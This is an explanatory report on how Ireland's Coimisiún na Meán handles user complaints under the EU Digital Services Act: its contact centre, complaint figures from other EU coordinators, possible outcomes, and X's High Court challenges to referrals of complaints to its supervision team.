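# Coimisiún na Meán's contact centre and its handling of user complaints under the EU Digital Services Act

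## The right to complain and the contact centre

Coimisiún na Meán (the Coimisiún) is Ireland's regulator for broadcasting, video-on-demand and online safety. It replaced the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland in March 2023. Since February 2024 it has also been Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that each EU country must appoint to oversee the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets duties for online services, including social networks, app stores and marketplaces. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to all other services in February 2024, according to the Coimisiún's *Annual Activity Report Pursuant to art. 55 of the Digital Services Act* (2025).

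Every service has some basic duties, such as writing clear terms and conditions, and online platforms have additional ones. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must assess and reduce the risks their services create.

A coordinator regulates the services that have their EU base in its own country, which gives Ireland an outsized role. In February 2024, John Evans, the Coimisiún's Digital Services Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that 13 of the 22 services the European Commission had designated as very large had their EU headquarters in Ireland. He estimated that Ireland also hosted at least 400 smaller providers (Oireachtas, *Operation and Resourcing of Coimisiún na Meán*, 2024). The European Commission shares supervision of the largest services.

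Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so complaints about them reach Dublin from across the EU. In RTÉ News' *'A bit of a cliff edge'*, an interview from the eve of the DSA's full application, Evans gave the example of a user in France, who would contact the French coordinator, which would assess the complaint and send it to Ireland. The German coordinator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and referred most of them to the Coimisiún because they concerned very large platforms with legal representatives in Ireland, according to MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025* (2026).

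### What Article 53 grants

The right to complain comes from Article 53 of the DSA. Better Regulation's *Article 53 Right to lodge a complaint* reproduces the text, which gives the right to "recipients of the service", meaning users, and to any organisation that a user has mandated to act for them. The complaint must allege that a provider of intermediary services, the DSA's broad term for companies that carry or host other people's content, infringed the DSA. The user sends it to the coordinator of the country where the user lives or has an establishment, wherever the provider is. That coordinator assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, sends it to the coordinator in the provider's country, with an opinion if it sees fit.

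Irish law handles such complaints under section 201 of the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a consolidated text of the statute; the section itself dates from February 2024. It allows "a person" to complain that a provider has failed to comply with the DSA, which reads a little wider than the EU wording. In practice the Coimisiún narrows it again. Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process* sets three conditions for a valid complaint:

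- the user is in Ireland, or elsewhere in the EU if another country's coordinator sent the complaint on;
- the provider has its establishment in Ireland;
- the complaint relates to a potential infringement of the DSA.

Some complaints then go to another authority, such as the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), which handles the DSA's rules on online marketplaces in Ireland.

People outside the field tend to misunderstand the third condition, which requires a complaint to allege something about the provider. "I could not find any way to report this post" meets that requirement, but "This post is vile" does not. The examples in Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Regulator* of what users can raise are mostly about the provider's conduct: trouble contacting a platform or reporting content to it, removed posts and suspended accounts, advertising, recommender feeds, and terms and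 conditions that offer children no protection.

### Four routes and one threatening post

Three other articles of the DSA give users options before or instead of complaining to the regulator, and news coverage has confused these routes. Fox's *Commisiún na Mean opens new complaint system for illegal online content*, on BreakingNews.ie, presented the Coimisiún's service as a complaint system for illegal content. That description better fits Article 16, under which users complain to the platform.

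Article 16 requires services that host content to run a notice and action system, through which people report content they believe is illegal. The system must be easy to access and use, as the Coimisiún stressed in a statement published in techbuzzireland's *Coimisiún na Meán rolls out nationwide campaign on the importance of reporting* (2024). The platform decides how to act on each report. Tiernan Kenny, the Coimisiún's director of communications, told the committee that a platform must remove illegal content once it becomes aware of it and tell the person who reported the content what action it took.

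The next step, under Article 20, is an appeal inside the platform. Users can appeal if the platform rejected their report or restricted their own post or account. Kenny gave the time limit as six months. The Austrian regulator RTR says in *What can I complain about?* that the system must be easily accessible and lead to swift, fair and non-arbitrary outcomes.

Under Article 21, a user can take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body. In 2024 the Coimisiún certified one, the Ireland-based Appeals Centre Europe, which began that November with disputes about TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Its decisions do not bind the platform. It has received over 30,000 cases, according to RTÉ News' *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Of these, 24,000 came between April 2025 and March 2026, and a little over half of those 24,000 fell within its scope.

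A complaint under Article 53 goes to a public authority and concerns whether the company met its legal duties, whereas Articles 16, 20 and 21 all lead to a decision about a piece of content or an account.

Suppose a user in Cork sees a post threatening a neighbour with violence. (If someone's life is in danger, the Coimisiún advises ringing the emergency services on 112.) The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to EU and national law, and a credible threat of violence is an offence in Ireland under a 1997 Act, so the user has good grounds to report the post. The platform replies that it sees nothing illegal and leaves the post up. The user cannot find a way to appeal.

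The first stage appears to have gone as Article 16 intends. The user found the reporting form, and the platform considered the report and gave an answer. The user thinks the answer is wrong, but disagreement alone does not show that the platform broke the law. The user has a straightforward DSA complaint about the second stage, because Article 20 requires a working appeal system and they could not find one. The same duty is at issue in the formal investigation of X that Coimisiún na Meán opened in November 2025.

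Article 21 is the better route for a user who still wants the post removed. Coimisiún na Meán describes the right as covering disputes about platforms' decisions, "including" complaints that the internal system failed to resolve. On that wording, a user who never managed to appeal internally could still go to a dispute body, provided that the body takes cases about that platform. The body could find that the post should come down, but it could not penalise the platform for having no appeal system.

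The user in the example could also complain that the platform was careless when it looked at the report, though this would be harder to establish. The Coimisiún might then have to read the post to judge whether the platform took proper care. Even if the complaint succeeds, the post may stay up.

None of the three validity conditions requires a user to appeal before complaining to the regulator, although Kenny presented the routes to the committee as a sequence, with the regulator "at the very end of the process". Such a requirement would be odd, since a user who could not find the appeal system would have no right to complain about its absence.

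### The contact centre

Most people with a problem of this kind will not know which article of the DSA covers it, and the contact centre exists partly to tell them. It opened on Monday 19 February 2024, two days after the DSA became fully applicable. Its purposes were to advise users on their rights and to gather intelligence for the Coimisiún's supervision and enforcement, according to the launch statement carried in Irish Legal News' *Coimisiún na Meán completes preparations for EU Digital Services Act* (2024).

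The Coimisiún outsourced the work to Fexco. Evans told the committee that contracting had been difficult because nobody knew how many complaints would come. The tender notice, which survives as Stotles' *Tender for the provision of Customer Contact Management Services*, required the contractor to log contacts, triage them, escalate them to head office and provide a facility for translating those from elsewhere in Europe into English. The planned term was 24 months with up to two one-year extensions, so the first term would have ended around February 2026 and the last possible extension would end around February 2028. The Coimisiún's current contact page does not name an operator.

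Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Report 2024* describes a service by phone, email and letter, in English and Irish, from 8am to 6pm on weekdays other than public holidays. The hours, phone number and email address were the same in mid-2026. Coimisiún na Meán's *Contact* page now also directs people to a separate reporting page for digital services and has an online form for general queries. In the annual report, Coimisiún na Meán had also promised webchat and Irish Sign Language by video. The *Contact* page now offers a sign-language interpreter, but only by appointment, and lists no webchat. Coimisiún na Meán's *Customer Charter* states that the regulator cannot give timelines to people who submit queries and complaints.

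Behind the phone line the procedure is simple enough. Staff acknowledge each contact and give it a case number, then work out whether it falls within the Coimisiún's remit. Coimisiún na Meán's *How we deal with reports/queries* lists what can follow. Staff may:

- advise the person, or point them to an organisation that can help;
- transfer the query to the CCPC or the European Commission, and tell the person so;
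- pass it to the User Complaints team as a possible DSA complaint, which starts the formal process.

The team that manages the contact centre gathers evidence and checks whether a complaint looks valid before escalating it. In 2024, the average query needed three to five interactions. A separate procedure covers sensitive cases, some of which involve the Irish police (the Garda Síochána) or Hotline.ie, a service for reporting illegal content.

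A query can be useful even if it never becomes a complaint. If several parents ring about the parental controls on one platform, the centre tells the staff who supervise that platform, and they raise the issue with the company. The Coimisiún therefore encourages people to get in touch even when it can do little for them individually.

Evans had told RTÉ News that his office was looking at "a little bit of a cliff edge" over the likely volume of complaints. By 28 February, nine days after the opening, 108 people had phoned or emailed, a volume that Evans called "quite manageable". Staff had escalated seven of those cases as potential breaches of the DSA, and the Irish Times headline on the hearing was about those seven. Of the other 101, some were complaints about broadcasters, which went to another part of the Coimisiún, and some were general questions about its remit. The rest came from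 people who wanted the Coimisiún to remove something they did not like, although the content was not necessarily illegal or against the platform's rules. Kenny did not say how many fell into each group.

### What the Coimisiún does not do, and the free-speech objection

Staff had to explain to that last group that removing content was not the Coimisiún's role. According to the guidance on complaints in Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act*, the Coimisiún does not moderate content, hear appeals against platforms' decisions on illegal content or judge disputes between users. It also has no power to make a platform take a post down immediately, and it tells the public that it may not be able to solve individual cases.

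These limits are real but slightly less clear-cut than they sound. Kenny told the committee that a user at the end of the process might complain that a platform had failed to remove illegal content after a report, and that the Coimisiún might then have to determine whether the content was illegal. To the user this would look much like an appeal, but the finding would serve to support a conclusion about the platform's conduct. Evans had said that it was not the Coimisiún's role to tell people what they can or cannot say, but when a committee member objected that threats of violence were surely an exception, he agreed that this was fair.

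Writing about the launch, the opinion site UnHerd called the Coimisiún a new censor. It said the centre would let members of the public "report on one another" for breaches of the DSA, and relayed a suggestion that the complaint function would end up targeting political dissidents.

A complaint under Article 53 of the DSA must allege that a provider failed in its duties, so the Coimisiún cannot treat a caller's objection to a neighbour's post as a DSA complaint. Staff will tell the caller to report the post to the platform. Claiming that the post is false would not help, because misinformation is not necessarily illegal. The DSA deals with misinformation mainly through the risk assessments of the very large platforms, where the European Commission takes the lead.

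The worry about dissidents remains after this correction, since people do report one another to platforms. Deputy O'Reilly of Sinn Féin, a member of the committee, raised the case of a platform that had removed a clip from an Irish podcast about the war in Gaza after an accusation of disinformation, and restored it when the presenters objected. Evans answered that the system had worked as it should. O'Reilly replied that she was worried that people can trigger the system by complaining about content they know is accurate but oppose politically. This seems the better version of UnHerd's argument. A platform that faces fines of up to 6% of turnover under the DSA has some reason to remove content first and reconsider later. But this pressure comes mostly from Article 16, and would exist without the contact centre.

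Article 53 could add to the pressure on platforms to remove lawful posts if people whose reports had failed began sending the Coimisiún complaints in bulk. Irish law offers some protection, since the Coimisiún can dismiss a complaint that is frivolous, vexatious or not made in good faith, and must let the provider respond before it decides on any action. A user whose lawful post has disappeared can also complain that the platform gave no reasons or offered no appeal. The person who wrote a disputed post is less protected. Section 201 requires the Coimisiún to notify the complainant and the provider but does not mention the writer, who would have to rely on the platform to defend the post, or appeal once it was gone.

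## How many complaints arrive, what they concern and which are referred elsewhere

Before Coimisiún na Meán can ask a platform to answer a complaint, section 201 of the Broadcasting Act 2009 requires it to assess whether the complaint comes under the DSA and whether another authority should deal with it. It does this in two stages, a validity test and then a jurisdiction test.

### The initial assessment

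The validity test applies the three conditions already described, and all three must hold before the Coimisiún can proceed.

The condition that the provider be established in Ireland seems to determine only whether the Coimisiún can decide a complaint itself. A user whose complaint fails the condition may still get an answer from another regulator. Suppose a user in Limerick has a complaint about a dating app whose only EU base is in Berlin. Article 53 requires the user to take it to the Irish coordinator. The Coimisiún can't decide it, because the app has no establishment in Ireland, but can send it to its German counterpart.

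The jurisdiction test sorts complaints by the DSA article they concern. The CCPC is responsible for Articles 30 to 32, which apply to marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. Its *Annual Report 2025* summarises these articles as covering the traceability of traders, compliance by design and consumers' right to information. For example, a marketplace must know who its sellers are and warn buyers if it learns that a seller has sold them something illegal.

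Only the European Commission enforces Articles 33 to 42, which set extra duties for very large online platforms and search engines, such as risk assessments, independent audits and a public archive of advertisements. The Coimisiún itself handles complaints about a provider's other duties if the provider is based in Ireland. These include complaints about the reporting forms and appeal systems of the very largest platforms, although the European Commission can act on those duties too.

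Two complaints about the same company can therefore go to different authorities. A complaint that a marketplace hides a seller's address goes to the CCPC, while a complaint that it gives users no way to report a counterfeit handbag falls under Article 16 and stays with the Coimisiún. Complaints about recommender feeds are harder to sort. The Coimisiún handles those under Article 27, which requires every online platform above a certain size to explain how its feed selects what people see. The European Commission handles those under Article 38, which requires only very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Few people who dislike their feed will know which article their complaint falls under, so the regulator has to sort the complaints.

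When the Coimisiún sends a complaint to the CCPC, the European Commission or another coordinator, it must tell the person who complained.

### The Grok images

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images. The Coimisiún directed the public to the police, Hotline.ie and the platform, and to itself if they had trouble reporting an image. The European Commission oversaw X's duties to assess and reduce risks.

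If a woman in Galway finds such an image of herself on X, the police can investigate whether someone has committed a crime, and reporting the image to X under Article 16 is the direct way to get it taken down. She does not need to make a DSA complaint at this point.

A user in Ireland has grounds for a complaint if X's reporting form does not work. The complaint passes the validity test because she is in Ireland, X has its European headquarters there, and a broken form is a potential infringement of Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The Coimisiún keeps the complaint because Article 16 is not reserved for the CCPC or the European Commission.

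She may well be angrier that X offered the tool at all. A complaint that X added an image generator without properly assessing the risks concerns Article 34, which is the European Commission's responsibility, so the Coimisiún would forward it to the Commission and tell her it had done so. Under the DSA, what she sees as one grievance becomes a report to the platform and two complaints to different regulators, in addition to anything she tells the police.

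### AGORA

If she had lived in Aarhus, she would have complained to the Danish coordinator, which would have passed the complaint about the form to the Coimisiún. Coordinators send each other complaints through AGORA, an information-sharing system that the European Commission provides. The Coimisiún has received complaints through it since February 2024 and gives them the same initial assessment as complaints from Irish users.

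The *Activity report 2025* (2026) of Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator that serves as Germany's coordinator, states that AGORA has no technical link to the German complaints portal. Staff therefore have to enter each complaint and its supporting documents by hand, and every complaint sent abroad needs an English translation. The regulator sent one case to the European Commission in 2025, by email.

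In *Dutch online platform watchdog struggling to connect with other EU member states*, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Dutch coordinator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), had difficulty passing complaints to its counterparts. The ACM received 256 complaints about online platforms in 2024, of which 156 concerned providers in other EU countries. The Coimisiún counted only 39 from the Netherlands that year. Some of the other 117 must have concerned providers based outside Ireland, so the gap does not show how many complaints were held up. The ACM was also still waiting for its full powers, which it says it received on 4 February 2025.

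The coordinators are trying to agree on a common method. ANCOM's *Annual Report of Romanian Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) says that a working group of the European Board for Digital Services, where the coordinators meet the European Commission, was drafting best-practice guidelines on complaint handling during 2025.

### The 2024 figures

The Coimisiún received 322 potential DSA complaints for assessment in 2024. People in Ireland submitted 68 of them. Coordinators in 19 other countries transmitted the remaining 254, or 79%. Coimisiún na Meán lists the countries:

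| Country of the sending coordinator | Complaints transmitted to Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 82 |
| Netherlands | 39 |
| Finland | 33 |
| Denmark | 19 |
| Austria | 13 |
| Greece | 11 |
| Czechia, Portugal | 8 each |
| Belgium, Sweden | 7 each |
| Hungary | 6 |
| Slovakia | 4 |
| Estonia, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Spain | 3 each |
| Bulgaria, Slovenia | 1 each |
| Total | 254 |

These numbers bear little relation to population. Finland, with under six million people, sent eleven times as many complaints as Italy or Spain. France sent none, although Evans had used a French user as his example of how the system would work. The differences probably reflect how well people know about the right to complain, how far each country had got in setting up its coordinator, and how readily that coordinator sends complaints on, more than how much trouble people have with Facebook.

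Most of the 322 complaints came from other coordinators, so they are not a share of the roughly 1,400 queries that the contact centre answered between February and December 2024. Only the 68 from people in Ireland could have started as queries to the centre, and even if all of them did, they would make up about 5% of the 1,400. That total also includes queries about radio and television programmes and about support for the Irish media sector.

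The Coimisiún received 322 complaints for assessment but has not published how many passed the validity test.

The Coimisiún transmitted one complaint to Germany and 12 to the CCPC, leaving 309 that it did not pass on. Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Activity Report* records none sent to the European Commission. That is a little surprising, because so many of the largest platforms are in Dublin and only the European Commission supervises how they handle systemic risks. This may be because people complain about what has happened to them, such as a lost account or an ignored report, and seldom about a company's risk assessment. Some complaints that involved both may also have stayed with the Coimisiún.

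The 12 complaints that went to the CCPC concerned Articles 30 and 31. The CCPC assessed each one, notified the marketplace and invited it to respond. The CCPC must consider the response when deciding what to do. By the end of the year, it had not opened a formal investigation as a result of any complaint.

In 2025 the CCPC received such complaints through AGORA. The main problem people reported was that they had difficulty identifying traders, often because the seller's details were incomplete or unclear. That December the CCPC checked in an online sweep whether marketplaces were clearly displaying key information about traders, as Article 30(7) requires. It does not link the sweep to the complaints, though both concern information about traders.

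### The rise in 2025

In March 2026, the only activity report on Coimisiún na Meán's DSA page was still the one for 2024. The best evidence on 2025 therefore comes from the countries that send complaints to the Irish regulator, several of which publish how many they sent.

Germany sent more complaints to the Coimisiún than any other country in 2024. Its Digital Services Coordinator recorded 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025, up from 824 in 2024, and forwarded 255 to other countries, up from 87. Ireland received 237 of the 255. heise online's *DSA Report*, an article on the German figures, puts the number sent to Ireland in 2024 at 83, one more than the Coimisiún counted.

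The Danish increase was steeper. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Annual Activity Report* (2026) shows 119 complaints sent to Ireland, about six times the 2024 figure. Three smaller coordinators also give a separate figure for Ireland: Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre, Luxembourg's Competition Authority and Malta's communications regulator (in MCA's *Annual Activity Report 2025*). The table compares their figures with the Coimisiún's count for 2024.

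| Country | Complaints its coordinator received, 2025 | Sent to Ireland, 2025 | Received by Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,033 | 237 | 82 |
| Denmark | 156 | 119 | 19 |
| Latvia | 59 | 14 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 62 | 8 | 3 |
| Malta | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 2,323 | 385 | 107 |

These five coordinators sent 385 complaints to Ireland in 2025, more than three and a half times as many as the year before. The Coimisiún received 254 from the whole of the EU in 2024, so transmitted complaints must have risen by at least half. The 2025 total is presumably well above 385, since the table omits the Netherlands and Finland, which sent the second and third most complaints in 2024.

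Coordinators spent much of 2024 hiring staff and building their systems, so the rise does not show that platforms had become worse. Germany and Denmark account for 356 of the 385, so most of the increase in the table comes from those two countries.

Germany's coordinator filters complaints before referring them to Ireland. By its own count, it sent the Coimisiún 237 of 2,033 complaints, or about 12%. MLex reported that Germany had referred most of its 2,000 or so complaints, but it may have confused referrals with complaints about very large platforms based in Ireland, which did make up the majority. Denmark sent Ireland about three quarters of the complaints it received.

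The Romanian coordinator, ANCOM, forwarded an even smaller share of its complaints. It received about 400 in 2025, of which 177 alleged that a provider had broken its obligations, and it forwarded eight. Many of the 177 concerned platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In Slovenia, AKOS handled 32 complaints, judged that 11 likely involved infringements and referred those to Ireland and the Netherlands.

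Article 53 allows this, because it requires a coordinator to send on a complaint only "where appropriate". Some filtering is useful, since a complaint with no evidence or no alleged infringement would fail the validity test in Dublin anyway. But a Dane's complaint about Instagram appears much more likely to reach the Irish regulator than a Romanian's, and the quality of the complaints is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Irish totals therefore measure what other coordinators choose to pass on, and greatly understate how many Europeans complain about platforms based in Ireland.

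### What people complain about

Coimisiún na Meán has published much less on what complaints are about than on where they come from. Its clearest figure is from September 2024, when it said that one in three complaints concerned difficulty reporting illegal content. It cited this figure, its own initial review and information from the contact centre as reasons for opening a review of platforms' reporting systems.

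The one-in-three figure came out more than three months before the end of the year, so applying it to the full 322 would be a guess.

The other two thirds are largely unexplained. The Coimisiún's two reports on 2024 break the complaints down by country, but not by platform or type of problem, and they identify the relevant articles only for the 12 complaints that went to the CCPC. The reports don't show how many complaints concerned X or TikTok, suspended accounts, or the safety of children.

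Coimisiún na Meán's *Complaints Insights Report* (2026) covers the number and types of complaints about broadcasting and video-on-demand received between March 2023 and December 2025. These follow a different procedure from DSA complaints, so none of the report's figures apply to the DSA.

According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), most complaints to Germany's coordinator in 2025 were about either platforms' poor explanations for restricting accounts and for removing or keeping content, or reporting systems that were hard to use. The second problem matches what the Coimisiún found a year earlier. The first is probably common among the Coimisiún's cases too, since Germany is their largest foreign source, although the German description covers all complaints, not just those sent abroad.

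In Luxembourg, most complaints related to illegal content, content moderation and the suspension or deletion of accounts, and the country's Competition Authority lists scams and cyberbullying among the main topics. Of the 57 complaints submitted directly there, 16 fell outside the DSA. In Romania, 222 of roughly 400 complaints reported content that the person considered illegal but did not allege that the provider had broken its obligations. The Irish contact centre had dealt with the same misunderstanding of what a complaint should cover when it opened.

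## How the Coimisiún decides a complaint, and X's court challenge

When a complaint passes the initial assessment, section 201 of the Broadcasting Act 2009 requires a further assessment. According to Coimisiún na Meán, staff must gather enough information to make an informed decision on any suspected infringement. They usually do this by asking the complainant for more detail, or by sending the provider a copy of the complaint with questions.

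Ireland passed its own Digital Services Act in February 2024 to give effect to the EU regulation of the same name. The Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), a consolidated text of the Irish statute, lets the Coimisiún disclose information to a provider where it considers this necessary and proportionate for considering a complaint. For example, to answer questions about a suspended account, a platform would need to know whose account it was. Complainants should therefore expect the platform to see what they wrote. Disclosure of sensitive personal data, such as details of someone's health or political opinions, must also comply with data protection law.

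Once staff have enough information, the Coimisiún tells both sides what action it proposes to take. It invites the provider to make representations by a set deadline, the only one in the published procedure. After considering the representations, it makes a final decision and notifies both sides in writing.

### The possible outcomes

The Coimisiún can:

- serve the provider with a compliance notice;
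- investigate the complaint;
- dismiss it as frivolous, vexatious, trivial or not made in good faith;
- take "such other action" as it considers appropriate, for example passing the complaint to its supervision team.

None of the four narrow grounds for dismissal covers a user who complains sincerely about something serious but is mistaken. The Coimisiún presumably closes such complaints under the last heading.

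A compliance notice is the quickest way to make a provider change something. If a Commissioner or an authorised member of staff believes that a provider has infringed certain articles of the DSA, they can direct an officer to serve one. The notice must state the grounds and what the provider has to do, or stop doing, by a given date. The provider has 14 days to appeal to the District Court, which can affirm the notice, cancel it, or cancel it and give directions. Failure to comply is an offence that carries up to six months in prison, a class B fine (at most €4,000) or both. The fine would be small for a company the size of X, but a notice does not prevent the Coimisiún from also taking heavier action.

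These notices can be used for only some of the duties in the DSA. Those duties include providing a reporting form under Article 16(1), and those on terms and conditions, contact points, deceptive design and the labelling of advertisements. The notices cannot be used for Article 17, which requires platforms to explain why they removed a post or restricted an account, or Article 20, which covers appeals within the platform. The gap matters because poor explanations were a leading subject of the German complaints.

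The Coimisiún could serve a compliance notice over a missing reporting form but not over a missing way to appeal, so the user in Cork who could not find a way to appeal is in a weaker position than one who could not find the reporting form. Perhaps the drafters wanted to keep notices for breaches that an officer can check quickly, though checking whether a platform has an appeal form also seems easy.

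A formal investigation can cover Articles 17 and 20 and can end in a large fine. But it is a major undertaking, and the Coimisiún cannot open one into a very large online platform if the European Commission has already started proceedings over the same infringement. Irish law also allows commitment agreements, in which a provider voluntarily makes binding promises to fix a problem and the Coimisiún can agree not to take specified steps in return. A provider that breaks its promises can face a financial penalty.

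The fourth outcome is therefore more important than its vague wording suggests. The Coimisiún could not sensibly open a formal investigation into every complaint. If it passes complaints about the same fault to the supervision team, the staff who monitor that platform can consider them together and question the company. The individual complaint may then end without a finding on whether the platform broke the law.

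### What a complainant can obtain

The Coimisiún invites only the provider to respond to the proposed action. It tells the complainant that the provider may make representations and what the deadline is. The Coimisiún says complainants are "not specifically informed" that they may also make representations.

This practice fits a little awkwardly with Article 53 of the DSA, which gives both parties the right to be heard, in accordance with national law. It can be defended on the grounds that the provider faces the sanction and the complainant has already had a say. But the provider may make factual claims that only the complainant can rebut, such as that the appeal button was always on the screen. An extra sentence in the letter to complainants would solve most of the problem.

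A complainant can get an assessment of the complaint and a written decision. The platform may also fix the fault for all users. The Coimisiún does not reverse platforms' decisions for individual users, and none of the four outcomes includes compensation. Under Article 54 of the DSA, users can claim compensation from the provider, in court if necessary, for loss that an infringement caused them.

The published procedure ends with the written decision. It does not provide for a later letter telling the complainant what the supervision team did with a complaint it received.

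A provider can appeal against a compliance notice. A complainant who disagrees with the final decision would probably have to seek judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Judicial review is expensive for someone disputing the loss of an account, but X can afford it and has used it repeatedly.

### X's case against referral to supervision

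In October 2025 the Coimisiún decided to pass information from user complaints about X's internal complaint-handling system to its supervision team for possible investigation. X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides the platform in the EU, asked the High Court to quash the decision.

Elon Musk and X Holdings Corp. challenged the formal investigation of X in a separate case. Another judge, Barry O'Donnell, rejected that challenge in November 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The two cases are easy to confuse because both concern X's appeal system and press reports described both as attempts to stop an investigation. X Internet Unlimited Company's case was about what the Coimisiún may do with a complaint after assessing it.

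X mainly argued that the Coimisiún had no power to make the referral. At a hearing in February 2026, its barrister Neil Steen said the Coimisiún could not pass on information from complaints it had concluded or left undetermined, or use that information for wider inquiries into X's systems, according to The Irish Times' *Social-media company X challenges Coimisiún na Meán over handling of complaints*. He called it a "semantic trick" to close a specific complaint and keep the contents for a systemic one. By July, according to Echo Live's *Elon Musk's 'X' accuses media watchdog of damaging its reputation*, he was saying that the Coimisiún could not turn complaints into "undead" ones for the supervision team to reanimate later.

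The Coimisiún replied that its powers allowed it both to refer the information and to appoint an authorised officer to investigate. Its barrister, David Fennelly, said in February that the supervision team already had the information and needed it to see how specific cases fit into a "broader picture" of online complaint systems. He accused X of trying to undermine the regulator's role in cases with implications across the EU.

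The Coimisiún seems to have had the better argument on the power to refer. The phrase "such other action" is very broad, and it would be strange if a parent's phone call to the contact centre could lead the supervision team to question a platform but a formal complaint could not. X would answer that section 201 sets out ways to finish dealing with a complaint, and that a referral only postpones the decision. That answer is somewhat persuasive if the supervision team later returns to the individual complaint, but much less so if it uses the complaint as evidence of how X's system works.

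X also objected that officials were exercising delegated powers and could not delegate them again to the supervision team. Steen said in July that an unknown officer would take over the decision-making. The Coimisiún maintained that it had referred information. If so, the objection looks weak, because reading a complaint for information about a platform is different from deciding it.

Steen also argued that both X and the complainants were entitled to know in advance what the Coimisiún proposed to do. He told the court in July that the Coimisiún had sent no notification about making submissions before the decision. If that was correct, this looks like X's best point, because according to the Coimisiún's own guide, it must notify both sides before acting on a complaint, and referral to supervision is one example of such action. The replies reported from the two hearings defend the power to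 refer but do not address notice.

Steen said the Coimisiún was "kicking the can down the road" when X and the complainants were entitled to an outcome. A referral left a "residual possibility" that the Coimisiún would investigate a matter it had apparently closed. Fennelly's point about the broader picture partly answers this by giving a reason to keep the information, but it does not establish when X could expect the matter to end.

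Complainants might well agree with X here, since someone who waits months for a decision and then learns that the complaint has gone to another team has reason to feel let down. But X was asking the court to quash the referral, and quashing it would not by itself have given any complainant a finding against X.

Steen argued that the lack of a definite decision was damaging X's reputation because the Coimisiún had publicly announced a formal investigation. The Coimisiún denied acting unlawfully, but Echo Live reports no separate reply on reputation. Any such damage probably came more from the announcement than from the referral. The referral was an internal step, and most people who know of it will have heard about it because X went to court.

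### The stay, the July hearing and the ruling

At the February hearing, X asked for a stay, an order that would have stopped the Coimisiún from using the complaint information until the court had decided the case. X argued that without a stay it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, legal uncertainty and costs it could not recover. It also argued that an investigation might finish before the court heard the challenge, leaving the court with nothing useful to decide. This is hard to reconcile with X's complaint that the Coimisiún was too slow, though X could reply that it wanted a prompt decision on the complaints and no further inquiry.

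In *X Internet Unlimited Company -v- Comisiún na Meán*, the judge, Ferriter (2026), refused the stay on 4 March. His judgment covered two sets of proceedings X had begun in 2025. The Kildare Nationalist's *X refused stay in Coimisiún na Meán High Court challenge* (2026) gives his main reasons. He thought X had overstated the harm it would suffer without a stay and understated the public interest in the "orderly operation" of the complaints process under the DSA and the Broadcasting Act. He said the Coimisiún was entitled at that stage to an assumption that its decisions were valid.

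Irish Courts Intelligence Briefing's *Legal & Court Judgments* (2026), a digest with visible errors, states that the judge applied *Okunade*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. His quoted remarks fit that account. Under *Okunade*, a judge considering a stay asks which course carries the least risk of injustice, and gives weight to letting public bodies carry out decisions that appear valid. The refusal therefore did not settle whether the referral was lawful. RTÉ's *Costs awarded against X after Coimisiún na Meán probe* reports that the court later ordered X to pay the Coimisiún's costs of the application.

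Ferriter heard the full challenge in July 2026, and X lost. X argued that the regulator was acting beyond its powers, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (8 October 2026). The October 2025 referral stands, and the supervision team can keep using the information.

If X had won on its widest argument, the Coimisiún could not have used compliance notices or referral to supervision to deal with complaints about appeal systems. In many cases, it would have had to open a formal investigation, dismiss the complaint, or find some other action that the court would accept. It would probably have dismissed more complaints or left more of them waiting.

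The case concerned only the Coimisiún's handling of the complaints, so X's defeat does not mean that it broke Article 20. The result alone also does not establish how far the supervision team may go in reopening a complaint that the Coimisiún has told both sides it has closed. X could try to take these points to a higher court. This would not be surprising, since it had already appealed against an earlier High Court defeat over the Coimisiún's Online Safety Code.

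### Five more cases

On 21 and 22 July 2026, X filed five more applications for judicial review, bringing its total since November 2025 to 12, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions* (2026). Of the earlier seven, one was the appeal over the Online Safety Code, two related to investigations under Article 20 and four concerned DSA complaints. Those four presumably include the two sets of proceedings in which Ferriter refused a stay. If the newspaper is right that the five new cases also concern complaints, nine of the 12 do.

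The new cases are believed to challenge individual decisions on complaints. When X filed them, the Coimisiún had not seen the court papers, and the High Court was not expected to hear them before November. The Irish Examiner suggested that X might be seeking a precedent to use in similar cases. No other technology company had challenged the Coimisiún in this way.

The October ruling should make these cases harder for X to win if they also challenge referrals to supervision, because High Court judges normally follow one another's decisions on the same point of law. The ruling would matter less if X is arguing that the Coimisiún misread the facts of a complaint or failed to give proper notice, because X could overturn an individual decision on such grounds even if it lost the general argument about powers. The court would then usually send the complaint back to the Coimisiún to decide again,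 and the complainant would have to wait longer.

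## How complaints feed reviews and formal investigations

Coimisiún na Meán received 322 complaints in 2024, none of which led it to open a formal investigation that year, according to its activity report. By September 2026 it had opened five DSA investigations within a year, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM's first probe under Online Safety Code* (2026). Two concern Meta, and the others concern X, TikTok and LinkedIn. Complaints were part of the background to all five, but the Coimisiún did not attribute any investigation to complaints alone.

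### Three teams

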